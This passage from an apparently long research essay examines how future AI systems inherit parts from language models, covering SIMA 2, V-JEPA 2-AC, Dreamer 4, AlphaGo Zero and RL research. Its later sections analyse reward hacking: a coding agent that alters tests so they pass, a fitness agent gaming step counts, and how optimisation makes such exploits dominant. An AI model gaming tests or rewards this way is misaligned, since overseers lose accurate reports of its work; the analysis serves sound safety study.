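4. The agent and Genie 3 repeat the second and third steps until the attempt ends.
5. A Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, giving credit for finishing the task and for avoiding unnecessary actions.
6. The team trains the agent on the scored attempts and runs the loop again.

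The agent therefore proposes actions, Genie 3 predicts the results and Gemini scores the attempt. In an experiment in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, another Gemini model also generated the tasks, focusing on skills the agent lacked. SIMA 2 uses the world model as a place to practise. It commits to each action before Genie 3 generates the result, whereas a planner would compare several predictions before acting.

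Scores on the street tasks often rose by 25 points or more. The improved agent also beat the original on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. In ASKA, the original agent reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score was higher than experienced human players'.

These scores need some caution because Gemini's judgments were used both to train the agent and to grade it. The team had adjusted Gemini's marking scheme to match human preferences on a small set of recordings. But if Gemini sometimes passed an agent that walked up to a campfire and stood there without putting it out, training would encourage that behavior and the scores would rise. A separate test in ASKA is more reassuring. When people gave the improved agent instructions and watched its progress, it built a shelter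 within an hour, well beyond where the original had stopped.

SIMA 2 also gives unusually direct evidence of what a language model contributes. All its gameplay training was in English, but it follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, and can work out that an axe emoji and a tree emoji mean "chop down a tree". These abilities must have come from Gemini. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, learned language from scratch and knew only the vocabulary in its training recordings. In Minecraft, which neither agent had trained on, SIMA 1 managed 2 of 50 kinds of task and SIMA 2 managed 26. SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning and other improvements, so this comparison doesn't isolate Gemini's effect.

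The gameplay training was just as necessary. Without it, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the training games and Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after the team had worked hard on the prompts. The finished agent still kept most of the original Flash-Lite's ability. It lost 8.4% of the original's score on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on difficult science questions.

### Control without a language model

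V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-planning variant of V-JEPA 2, shows how far a system can get with no language model in the control loop. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, froze the video encoder and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on top of it. Given a representation of the present scene and a possible movement, the predictor estimates the representation of the next scene. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, and the planner looks for the movement a that minimises

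E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁,

where s is the position of the robot's hand, z represents the present scene, P is the predictor and z_goal represents the photograph. The bars with the subscript 1 mean adding up the differences between the two lists of numbers. A small E means that the predicted scene looks much like the goal.

The planner starts with 800 random movements, predicts the result of each and scores them all with E. It keeps the best, generates another 800 similar to those, and repeats this for ten rounds. Then the robot makes one movement, takes a new picture and plans again. Planning takes 16 seconds per movement. Cosmos, which has to generate video to make its predictions, takes four minutes per movement with a tenth as many movements to score.

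V-JEPA 2-AC picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%, using robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. Octo, an open vision-language-action model, succeeded in 15% and 10%. This doesn't show that V-JEPA 2-AC would outperform controllers like π0, because Octo uses a pretrained language model only to encode written instructions, and in this comparison it received its goals as images. Its main network was trained from scratch on robot data. V-JEPA 2-AC grasped the box in only 25% of trials when grasping was the whole task, and the researchers had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked.

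Random proposals are good enough for this robot because only seven numbers describe each movement. They wouldn't work for an agent that has to write an email or fix a program, since almost every random string of words is useless. For those tasks, a language model is the obvious source of better proposals.

Dreamer 4 uses no language model, though its task is much longer. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. They first trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded play, then taught it to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. In the last stage, the agent practised inside the world model rather than in the real game, and was trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions that earned more predicted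 reward.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds by learning only from recordings, and it did so in 0.7% of its hour-long attempts. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of attempts and an iron pickaxe, a late step on the way to diamonds, in 29%. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported that an earlier Dreamer had found diamonds without learning from people, but that agent needed up to 100 million steps of practice in the real game. A robot learning by trial and error on that scale would cause a lot of damage.

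Hafner and colleagues also built an agent from Gemma 3, a vision-language model that had far more pretraining than Dreamer 4, and trained it on the relevant parts of the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of attempts, which was better than an agent trained from scratch to imitate the players, so Gemma's pretraining helped. But an agent that started from the Minecraft world model did better still, even before practice in imagination. For this task, learning to predict video of the game was better preparation than learning from a vast amount of text and images.

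SIMA 2's results in Minecraft suggest that a language model would have helped Dreamer 4 handle games it hadn't trained on. Dreamer 4 trained on thousands of hours of Minecraft video and became fairly good at a long task in the game. SIMA 2 trained on other games but could still do about half the kinds of Minecraft task it was given, because its language model, Gemini, had already learned what coal, spiders and crafting tables were. The two tests differ too much to compare scores directly, but they suggest a trade-off between deep skill in one game and competence across many.

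People also did part of the planning for V-JEPA 2-AC and Dreamer 4. To move a cup, V-JEPA 2-AC received three photographs, showing the cup in its grip, near its destination and in place, and switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule. Dreamer 4 received a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks that led to diamonds. In SIMA 2, Gemini Pro breaks jobs into steps like these. Assran and colleagues say that moving an object without intermediate images remains a problem for future work, and that language would be a more natural way to state goals. We don't yet know whether a planner of this kind can learn to set its own intermediate goals, or whether its makers will give that job to a language model.

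Dreamer 4 also inherits its general training recipe from language models. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover Dreamer 4, notes that both are trained by pretraining a large transformer on varied data, then improving its behaviour through reinforcement learning on experience it generates itself. Systems trained this way can share problems, since an agent that learns from predicted rewards may find actions whose predicted rewards are too high.

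Some industrial systems use a language model but leave operating decisions to other models. In IBM's *Beyond language*, Anuradha Bhamidipaty, an engineer at the company, describes tools for managing bridges and other large structures. Language models read the equipment manuals, tidy the maintenance records and write summaries. Separate models, trained on operating data, forecast what will happen and choose what to do. She explains that a made-up machine fault could set off a real repair, whereas a made-up reference in a summary is an inconvenience. The language models' role in these tools is close to the limited one that LeCun foresees for them. IBM sells the tools, and the article reports no test of whether the separation works. A language model's errors could still affect the forecasts if it misreads a manual and sets up the forecasting model wrongly.

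### Moving trained weights into a new architecture

Language models can also remain in use if another architecture replaces the transformer. The main alternative for text is the state-space model, which keeps a running summary of fixed size as it reads a sequence. A transformer instead looks back at every earlier token each time it produces a new one, which takes more computation as the text gets longer.

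The two designs have enough in common for developers to copy weights from one to the other. In a transformer's attention layer, each token t produces three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer compares the present query with every earlier key and mixes the values according to how well they match. If we leave out a step that rescales the matches, the output is

oₜ = Σ (qₜ · kₛ) vₛ, summed over all tokens s up to t.

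The same output can be written as oₜ = Sₜqₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ. The table of numbers S is a running summary that is updated with each new token but stays the same size, so the layer no longer has to revisit earlier tokens. State-space models such as Mamba add controls that let old information fade, but they still have places for the same three sets of weights.

In 2024 Junxiong Wang, Tri Dao and colleagues used this similarity to convert Llama 3 8B into a hybrid model. They copied attention weights into Mamba layers, kept a fraction of the original attention layers and trained the result to match the original model's output. The conversion took about 20 billion tokens of training, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3 itself. Another group, led by Aviv Bick and Albert Gu, removed all the attention layers from a smaller model, Phi-1.5, and needed about 3 billion tokens.

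Developers can convert a language model into a diffusion language model too. An ordinary model writes from left to right, while a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, working on many positions at once. It can use the same layers if developers remove the restriction that stops each position from using information from later ones. Chen and colleagues also removed this restriction from the Llama layers in VL-JEPA.

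Reusing a language model saves less for diffusion models than for state-space models, but the saving is still large. Dream 7B, a diffusion model released in 2025, started from Qwen2.5 7B and trained on 580 billion tokens, using about 25,000 hours of processor time on NVIDIA H800 chips. LLaDA, a diffusion model of similar size, started from scratch and used 2.3 trillion tokens and about 130,000 hours on the same kind of chip. The two models trained on different data, so the figures give only a rough idea of the saving. They also leave out the computation used to train Qwen, which had already been done.

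These conversions weaken one argument for a fresh start. Leventov's forecast allowed for transformers without a language model, but the reverse is also possible. A laboratory could announce that it had moved beyond the transformer even though most of its new system's knowledge came from an old one. To find out whether a system with a new architecture inherited anything from older models, one would have to check where its weights came from.

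Copying works only when the new design has a place for each of the old sets of weights, and both kinds of converted model still process text. Developers could not copy Llama's attention weights into the sort of brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects unless that algorithm happened to contain similar layers, but they could still use the language model as a teacher or a judge.

### Counting parts and allowing for cheapness

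The table lists which parts of each system came from a language model and how they entered.

| System | What came from a language model | Route | Other main parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-JEPA | Predictor and text encoder | Starting weights; teacher for some captions | Video encoder |
| AlphaProof | Proof network; translator of practice problems | Starting weights; teacher | Tree search, Lean |
| AlphaEvolve | Proposer of new programs | Working module | Evolutionary search, scoring program |
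| π0 | Backbone | Starting weights | Action network |
| GR00T N1 | Backbone | Starting weights | Action head |
| Gemini Robotics | Backbone | Starting weights | Action decoder |
| SIMA 2 | Agent, annotator, instructor and scorer | All four | Genie 3 |
| IBM's asset tools | Reader of manuals and writer of summaries | Working module | Forecasting models |
| Dream 7B | Nearly the whole network | Starting weights | Diffusion training |
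| V-JEPA 2-AC | Nothing in the control loop | None | Video encoder, predictor, sampling planner |
| Dreamer 4 | Nothing | None | World model, reinforcement learning |

Nine of the eleven systems use a language model, but this is weak evidence that successors will need one. The eleven are prominent examples, not a random sample. Research teams also have a reason to reuse language models even if successors won't need them, because open weights are free to download and come with working software. A team that wants to test one new idea can use existing components for everything else.

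Both VL-JEPA and *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) reuse Llama-3.2-1B. *ER-JEPA* starts with an existing method that adds JEPA-style training to a language model, and has the model revisit old examples as it learns. This raised accuracy from 68.75% to 83.65%, with the same amount of computation, on a test that asks for search patterns matching a written description. The experiment was affordable because the model was small and already trained. It shows a way to improve Llama, but it could not show whether a JEPA needs a language model, because every version compared had one.

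The two systems without a language model have the opposite bias. Their developers wanted to show what world models can do, and chose tasks with goals they could specify using a picture or a known sequence of steps. They did not test V-JEPA 2-AC on tasks like planning a dinner for someone with a nut allergy, which requires knowledge that is common in text but hard to learn from video of robot arms.

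The low cost of reusing language models is part of the evidence for the weak version of the hybrid claim. Future developers will also have old language models available, and if reuse saves them most of the cost of training, many will reuse them. Large companies have the same incentive as universities. For example, Google already owned Gemini when the SIMA Team needed a model that understood instructions. The low cost makes existing systems weaker evidence for the strong version, because a part that costs nothing to include will turn up in many systems that could do without it.

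The few experiments that removed or replaced a language model had mixed results. VL-JEPA lost about two points on one kind of task without Llama's weights, and Dreamer 4 did better than an agent built on Gemma 3. AlphaEvolve did worse with a weaker language model, and SIMA 2, which uses Gemini, could do far more in unfamiliar games than SIMA 1. The language model seems to matter least when a system has plenty of data about one narrow world, and most when it has to follow open-ended instructions, cope with unfamiliar settings or propose programs. A general-purpose successor would have to do that kind of open-ended work, so these results lend some support to the strong version, though SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 differ in too many ways to settle it. For narrower machines, such as a robot arm on a production line, a developer with a safety reason to leave out the language model might lose very little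 by doing so.

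## When the inherited part was later removed

Developers sometimes start with an inherited part and later find that they can do without it. DeepMind's game-playing programs began with a network trained on human games of Go, but they had stopped imitating people within two years. The network had learned what people usually do, and it proposed moves for a search to examine. This job was similar to a language model's, although the network was not one.

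### From human games to self-play

Go players choose from about 250 legal moves at each turn. To narrow the search, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to predict the moves of strong players on an online server. It predicted the human move correctly 57% of the time. A copy of the network, trained further by playing against earlier versions of itself, beat the original in more than 80% of games.

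The finished program, AlphaGo, still used the original network to propose moves, because it worked better in the search than the stronger copy. The researchers thought this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning had made the copy concentrate on the single best one. Human games therefore influenced AlphaGo by two of the four routes, through the copy's starting weights and through a working module in the search. A later version of similar design beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016.

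AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network of random weights and trained it as follows:

1. Given a position, the network assigns a probability p to each move and makes an estimate v of who will win.
2. A search uses these numbers to explore 1,600 continuations, and produces a new set of move probabilities, π.
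3. The program chooses a move using π, and plays on until the game ends in a win (z = 1) or a loss (z = −1).
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where the sum covers all the moves.

The first term is large when the network predicts the winner badly, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The search usually finds stronger moves than the network would alone, so the network improves by learning to imitate them. The next search then uses the improved network's predictions.

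Later programs removed more of what people had supplied. The table gives the main steps. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| Program | What it learned from | Reported hardware | What its makers removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 29.4 million positions from 160,000 human games, then self-play | 50 graphics chips for about four weeks | – | Beat the European champion 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million games of self-play in three days | 64 graphics chips for training | Human games and handcrafted descriptions of the board | Beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
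| AlphaZero | Self-play at Go, chess and shogi | 5,000 TPUs for playing, 64 for training | Methods specific to Go | Lost none of 100 games to Stockfish, a leading chess program |
| MuZero | Self-play at the same games, and practice at Atari video games | 1,000 TPUs for playing, 16 for training, per board game | The rules of the game inside the search | Matched AlphaZero |

Giving up human games explains only part of AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win, because it also had a better network design. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent. It had the same network design and training method but began with human games and kept the handcrafted features. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting them, but AlphaGo Zero overtook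 it in playing strength within 24 hours.

AlphaZero used the same method for three games. It no longer used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value, which isn't true of chess (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong.

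AlphaZero still needed people to write down the rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules inside the search with a learned world model. Given a summary of the current position and a proposed move, the model predicts a summary of the next position, the best replies and the likely winner. The summary doesn't have to resemble a board, and the search has no list of legal moves for the predicted positions. Outside the search, the human-written rules still determined which moves were legal in the actual game and who had won.

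### What made removal possible

According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote of AlphaGo Zero that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. But Go has features that make it unusually easy for such systems to do so.

A program can practice Go quickly and safely. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second for three days, and losing a game did no damage. The rules also determine the score exactly, so nobody has to judge who won. Even a beginner that plays at random gets useful feedback, because one of two random players still wins.

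MuZero's results on 57 Atari games show what happens when one of these conditions fails. MuZero beat the previous best program in 42 of them, after the equivalent of more than ten years of continuous play at each game. But it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human average was 4,753. The player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key before earning any points, and a program that moves at random almost never gets that far. MuZero had plenty of practice and an exact score, but it had nothing to learn from because the score never changed.

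Few open-ended tasks meet all three conditions. Formal mathematics comes close, though even AlphaProof began with a pretrained network. A system can easily practice programming and housework, at least in a simulator, but no exact score measures everything the user wants.

Running a business is harder still, because real experience can't be sped up and it may be unclear afterwards which decisions caused the profit. A developer could simulate the customers, but the simulation would need a model of how people talk and behave, and a language model is the obvious choice. The developer would then have moved the language model out of the agent and into the simulation used to train it.

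### DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept its pretrained base

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason without the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, mainly rewarding correct final answers. It reported that the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

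Despite its similar name, DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not start from random weights as AlphaGo Zero did. It started from a network that had already learned from trillions of tokens, including a great deal of mathematics. DeepSeek then restored some demonstrations for its next model, DeepSeek-R1, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages.

DeepSeek had good reason to keep the pretrained base. A network with random weights that chooses among 100,000 tokens has about a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a particular ten-token answer, so it would never earn a reward to learn from. Pretraining gets a language model past this stage, as the human games did for AlphaGo. DeepMind could remove the human games because random play was also a good enough starting point, but nobody has found an equally good substitute for pretraining on text.

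### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add to what a language model learned in pretraining. If it can teach entirely new abilities, the pretrained base might matter less as training continues. But if it mainly selects among existing abilities, the base will limit what the finished system can do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found evidence for selection. They compared models before and after training with checkable rewards, mostly using versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Instead of asking only how often a model was right, they gave it many attempts and asked whether any of them succeeded. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

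pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt would solve about 1% of the problems with one attempt at each, but about 92% with 256 attempts. A model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest would score 60% however many attempts it had, so it would score much higher than the first model at k = 1 and much lower at k = 256.

The real models showed a milder version of this pattern. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In a separate run, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

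A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics questions, the base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had solved. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the result, at least on that set.

Yue and colleagues found that training a base model on reasoning written by a stronger model extended the range of problems it could solve. The trained model outperformed the base model no matter how many attempts both were given. This is inheritance through a teacher, and it suggests that developers who want new abilities cheaply will have a reason to train their systems on the output of existing language models.

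Several later papers dispute the claim that reinforcement learning only selects among answers the base model could already produce. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead of comparing averages. After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed others that the base model had solved. The average can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. The paper attributes the losses to overtraining, and finds that training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) above the base model's on difficult tests.

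*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into complex ones that the base model lacked. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about one time in three. Whether that counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

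Researchers have also studied the models' internals, with conflicting results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and clearly present by the end. But *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors. The two papers measured different things, so both could be right.

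Two reviews partly reconcile these findings. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training mostly sharpens a model on tasks it can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that longer training has extended what models can solve on some difficult programming tasks, while progress on others has levelled off.

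Selection can greatly improve a system if it continues for long enough. AlphaGo Zero's random network gave every legal move some probability, so every game it later played was possible from the start, even though it could not yet play well. It kept improving because the search found better moves than the network proposed, and because the program added random noise so that it might try any move. A language model trained in the usual way learns only from answers it happens to produce. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, or practice in environments where a model acts over many turns, might overcome the limit they found.

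Even if the critics are right, they haven't shown that developers can remove the base model. Every language model in these experiments began with pretrained weights, and the dispute is about how far further training moved it from them. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already assigns reasonable probability to the outputs the developer wants.

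### Silver's bet on experience

David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo and its successors, thinks the same approach can go much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argue that human data can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They expect agents to learn mainly from their own actions, over long periods, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. An agent helping someone get fit, for example, might earn rewards tied to the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

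This proposal replaces an exact score with measurements, which are easier to find but easier to game. A fitness agent could raise someone's step count by persuading them to walk on an injured ankle. Silver and Sutton suggest that user feedback could correct the choice of measurements as the agent learns. That might work well when the user notices the problem quickly, but less well when the harm takes years to appear.

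Their essay predicts that data from experience will eventually dwarf human data. That could happen without developers abandoning language models, since every agent could still begin with a pretrained network. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver was leaving Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company's plan is more radical. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which explains why the venture capital firm Sequoia is backing Silver, Huang and Lin describe a system that will discover all its knowledge for itself: "No pre-training. No imitation." The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), has also invested.

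The company hopes to recreate the conditions that made AlphaGo Zero possible for much more than games. Sequoia's partners say the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", so much depends on how the company builds it. If engineers write the simulator and its scores by hand, the agent might inherit nothing from language models, but the world may be too simple to teach it law or medicine. If a language model sets the tasks or marks the results, as Gemini did for SIMA 2, the agent will start without a language model's weights but still learn from a language model's tasks or scores.

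A system that succeeded without any of these would be strong evidence against lasting inheritance. Ineffable Intelligence's backers have described an aim but no results, so for now the best evidence comes from games.

### Inheritance as a passing stage

The history of Go shows that we can't safely assume later successors will keep what the first ones contain. AlphaGo Zero appeared only nineteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and leaving out the human games made the program simpler and stronger. This is evidence against the strong version of the hybrid claim, under which systems continue to depend on language models as they improve. The inherited part will probably be temporary in fields where practice takes few resources, success can be measured exactly, and a beginner can sometimes succeed. It may last much longer in open-ended work, because text remains the only practical source of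 much of what an agent needs to know.

But systems can become very capable before the inherited part is removed. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol still used a network trained on human games to choose which moves to consider. If general-purpose AI follows the same path, the first systems that outperform people may still depend on a pretrained language model, and their developers will have to make them safe before anyone learns how to remove that model.

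## How search and reinforcement learning change what is inherited

If the first very capable systems rely on a pretrained language model, their safety will depend partly on how further optimisation changes the model's habits. A language model that cheats once in a thousand attempts could become part of a system that cheats about as rarely, or one that cheats nearly every time.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

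When developers use a KL penalty to keep a model near its starting point, they maximise a quantity that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write as

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here x is a complete output, such as a plan. The original model gives it probability π₀(x), and the trained system gives it probability π(x). The reward for x is r(x), and E[r(x)] is the trained system's average reward. KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the trained system's outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. At β = 1, each nat subtracts one unit of reward.

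The best possible choice of π is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the first formula gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory, so x can be a long series of steps as well as a single answer.

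Suppose a coding agent can follow an honest plan, which is to fix the program, or an exploit, which is to alter the tests so that they all pass. The honest plan has a prior probability of 0.999 and earns a reward of 1, because a few difficult tests still fail. The exploit has a prior probability of 0.001 and earns a reward of 2. By the formula, training multiplies the odds of the exploit against the honest plan by exp(1/β).

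| β | Odds of the exploit multiplied by | Exploit's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

A system that always used the exploit would be log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the original model. At β = 1, the penalty for that distance is 6.9 units of reward, so the exploit isn't worth using for a gain of one unit. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.69, which is less than the gain.

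The result also depends on the exploit receiving a higher reward than honest work. If both plans received a reward of 1, exp(r/β) would be the same for both, and the exploit's share would stay at 0.1% for any β. In this model, a reward function that scores cheating the same as honest work is therefore much less dangerous than one that scores it higher.

### Choosing the best of n samples

Search can have a similar effect without changing the language model. In *best-of-n selection*, the model writes n answers and a scoring program keeps the highest-scoring one. If the exploit has probability p on each attempt and always scores highest, the chance of selecting it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the formula for pass@k. With p = 0.001, the chance is 1.6% at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000.

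Researchers use the expression log n − (n − 1)/n to measure how far best-of-n moves a system from the original model. It gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Many papers treated this as the exact KL divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their proof assumes independent samples, a finite number of possible outputs and no ties in the scores. Mroueh (2024) derived the bound more generally in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, including for continuous outputs.

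The bound is close to the true value when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, which requires n² times the probability of the most likely output to be far below 1. This condition may hold for long essays, but it fails badly for short answers. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the model draws, but the bound grows without limit. In the coding example, the true divergence at n = 1,000 is about 3.7 nats, while the bound is 5.9. Even 5.9 nats might sound modest to a developer who didn't know that it is compatible with cheating 63% of the time.

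Weak optimisation leaves a successor with most of the language model's habits. It will probably still write clearly and mostly behave decently, but it will also keep faults such as refusals that fail when someone rewords a request. Strong optimisation can remove common faults that lower the score, and can make a rare fault dominant if it raises the score. A tester who drew 1,000 samples from the original coding model would have a 37% chance of seeing no exploits, although training at β = 0.1 would make exploits the usual behaviour. Testing a language model before building on it can therefore miss the fault that matters most in the successor.

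### Where the formula fails

The formula describes the best possible result of training, which real training may never reach. At a low β, it may assign a large share of the probability to an exploit with a starting probability of one in a billion, but a training run with a million attempts will probably never find that exploit. Better exploration would help the system discover both good plans and exploits.

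The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies the effect of this sharing in a transformer small enough to calculate the probability of every answer. The model learned 64 multiplication problems from a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Before this training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. According to the formula, training should not have changed this figure, because both answers earned the same reward.

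Training reduced the figure to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, but raised it to an average of 16% when all 64 problems had the same one. One run out of ten, which ended at 56%, accounts for that rise, but at three times the learning rate the figure rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Training on a problem where a wrong answer is rejected makes that answer less likely on the other problems too, and training on one where it is accepted makes it more likely. Giving every problem its own weights removed the effect. If the same thing happens in large models, a habit that gets past nearly every checker, such as confidently reporting success, will be more likely to spread than a trick that gets past only one.

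Some developers don't use a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work on GLM-4.5 and Olmo omits it. Korbak and colleagues show that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. In the coding example, the exploit's share would be 100% however rare it was at first, provided that training found it. The original model would then affect the result mainly by influencing what the system tried. The history of AlphaGo Zero suggests that a system trained for long enough under these conditions can move far from its starting point.

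Repeated training can weaken a penalty even when developers keep it. Suppose they train the coding agent at β = 0.2, then use the result as the new starting point and train again at the same β. Each round multiplies the odds of the exploit by 148, so after two rounds they have grown 22,026-fold, the same as after one round at β = 0.1. The exploit becomes dominant even though each round looks cautious compared with the model before it.

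Continued training can also make the errors a checker accepts more common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. As wrong answers make up more of what the checker accepts, they contribute more to the next training step, which can raise their share further. Other effects of training can counteract this, so the share need not grow. But if it does, reward can rise while accuracy falls. For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 70% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 30%, correct answers fall from 54% to 49% of all answers.

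Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the checker's verdicts alone, even with a complete record of training. The record looks the same whether an accepted answer is right or wrong, because the checker rewards both equally. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell as reward rose, and a correction based on independent audits of some answers reversed the decline. Their analysis assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer and never changes, but developers often repair a checker when they notice a system exploiting it.

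### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A *reward model* is a network, usually built from a language model, that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models on data labelled by the large one, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones by reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection.

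The score from the smaller reward model kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score R roughly followed

R = d(a − bd) for best-of-n selection, and
R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on results with up to 1,000 samples, then used it to correctly predict the results with up to 60,000.

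Bigger reward models and more data gave better true scores. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and did not improve the best true score for a given divergence, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve a similar amount of optimisation, so a limit of 10 nats, for example, would allow less optimisation with reinforcement learning.

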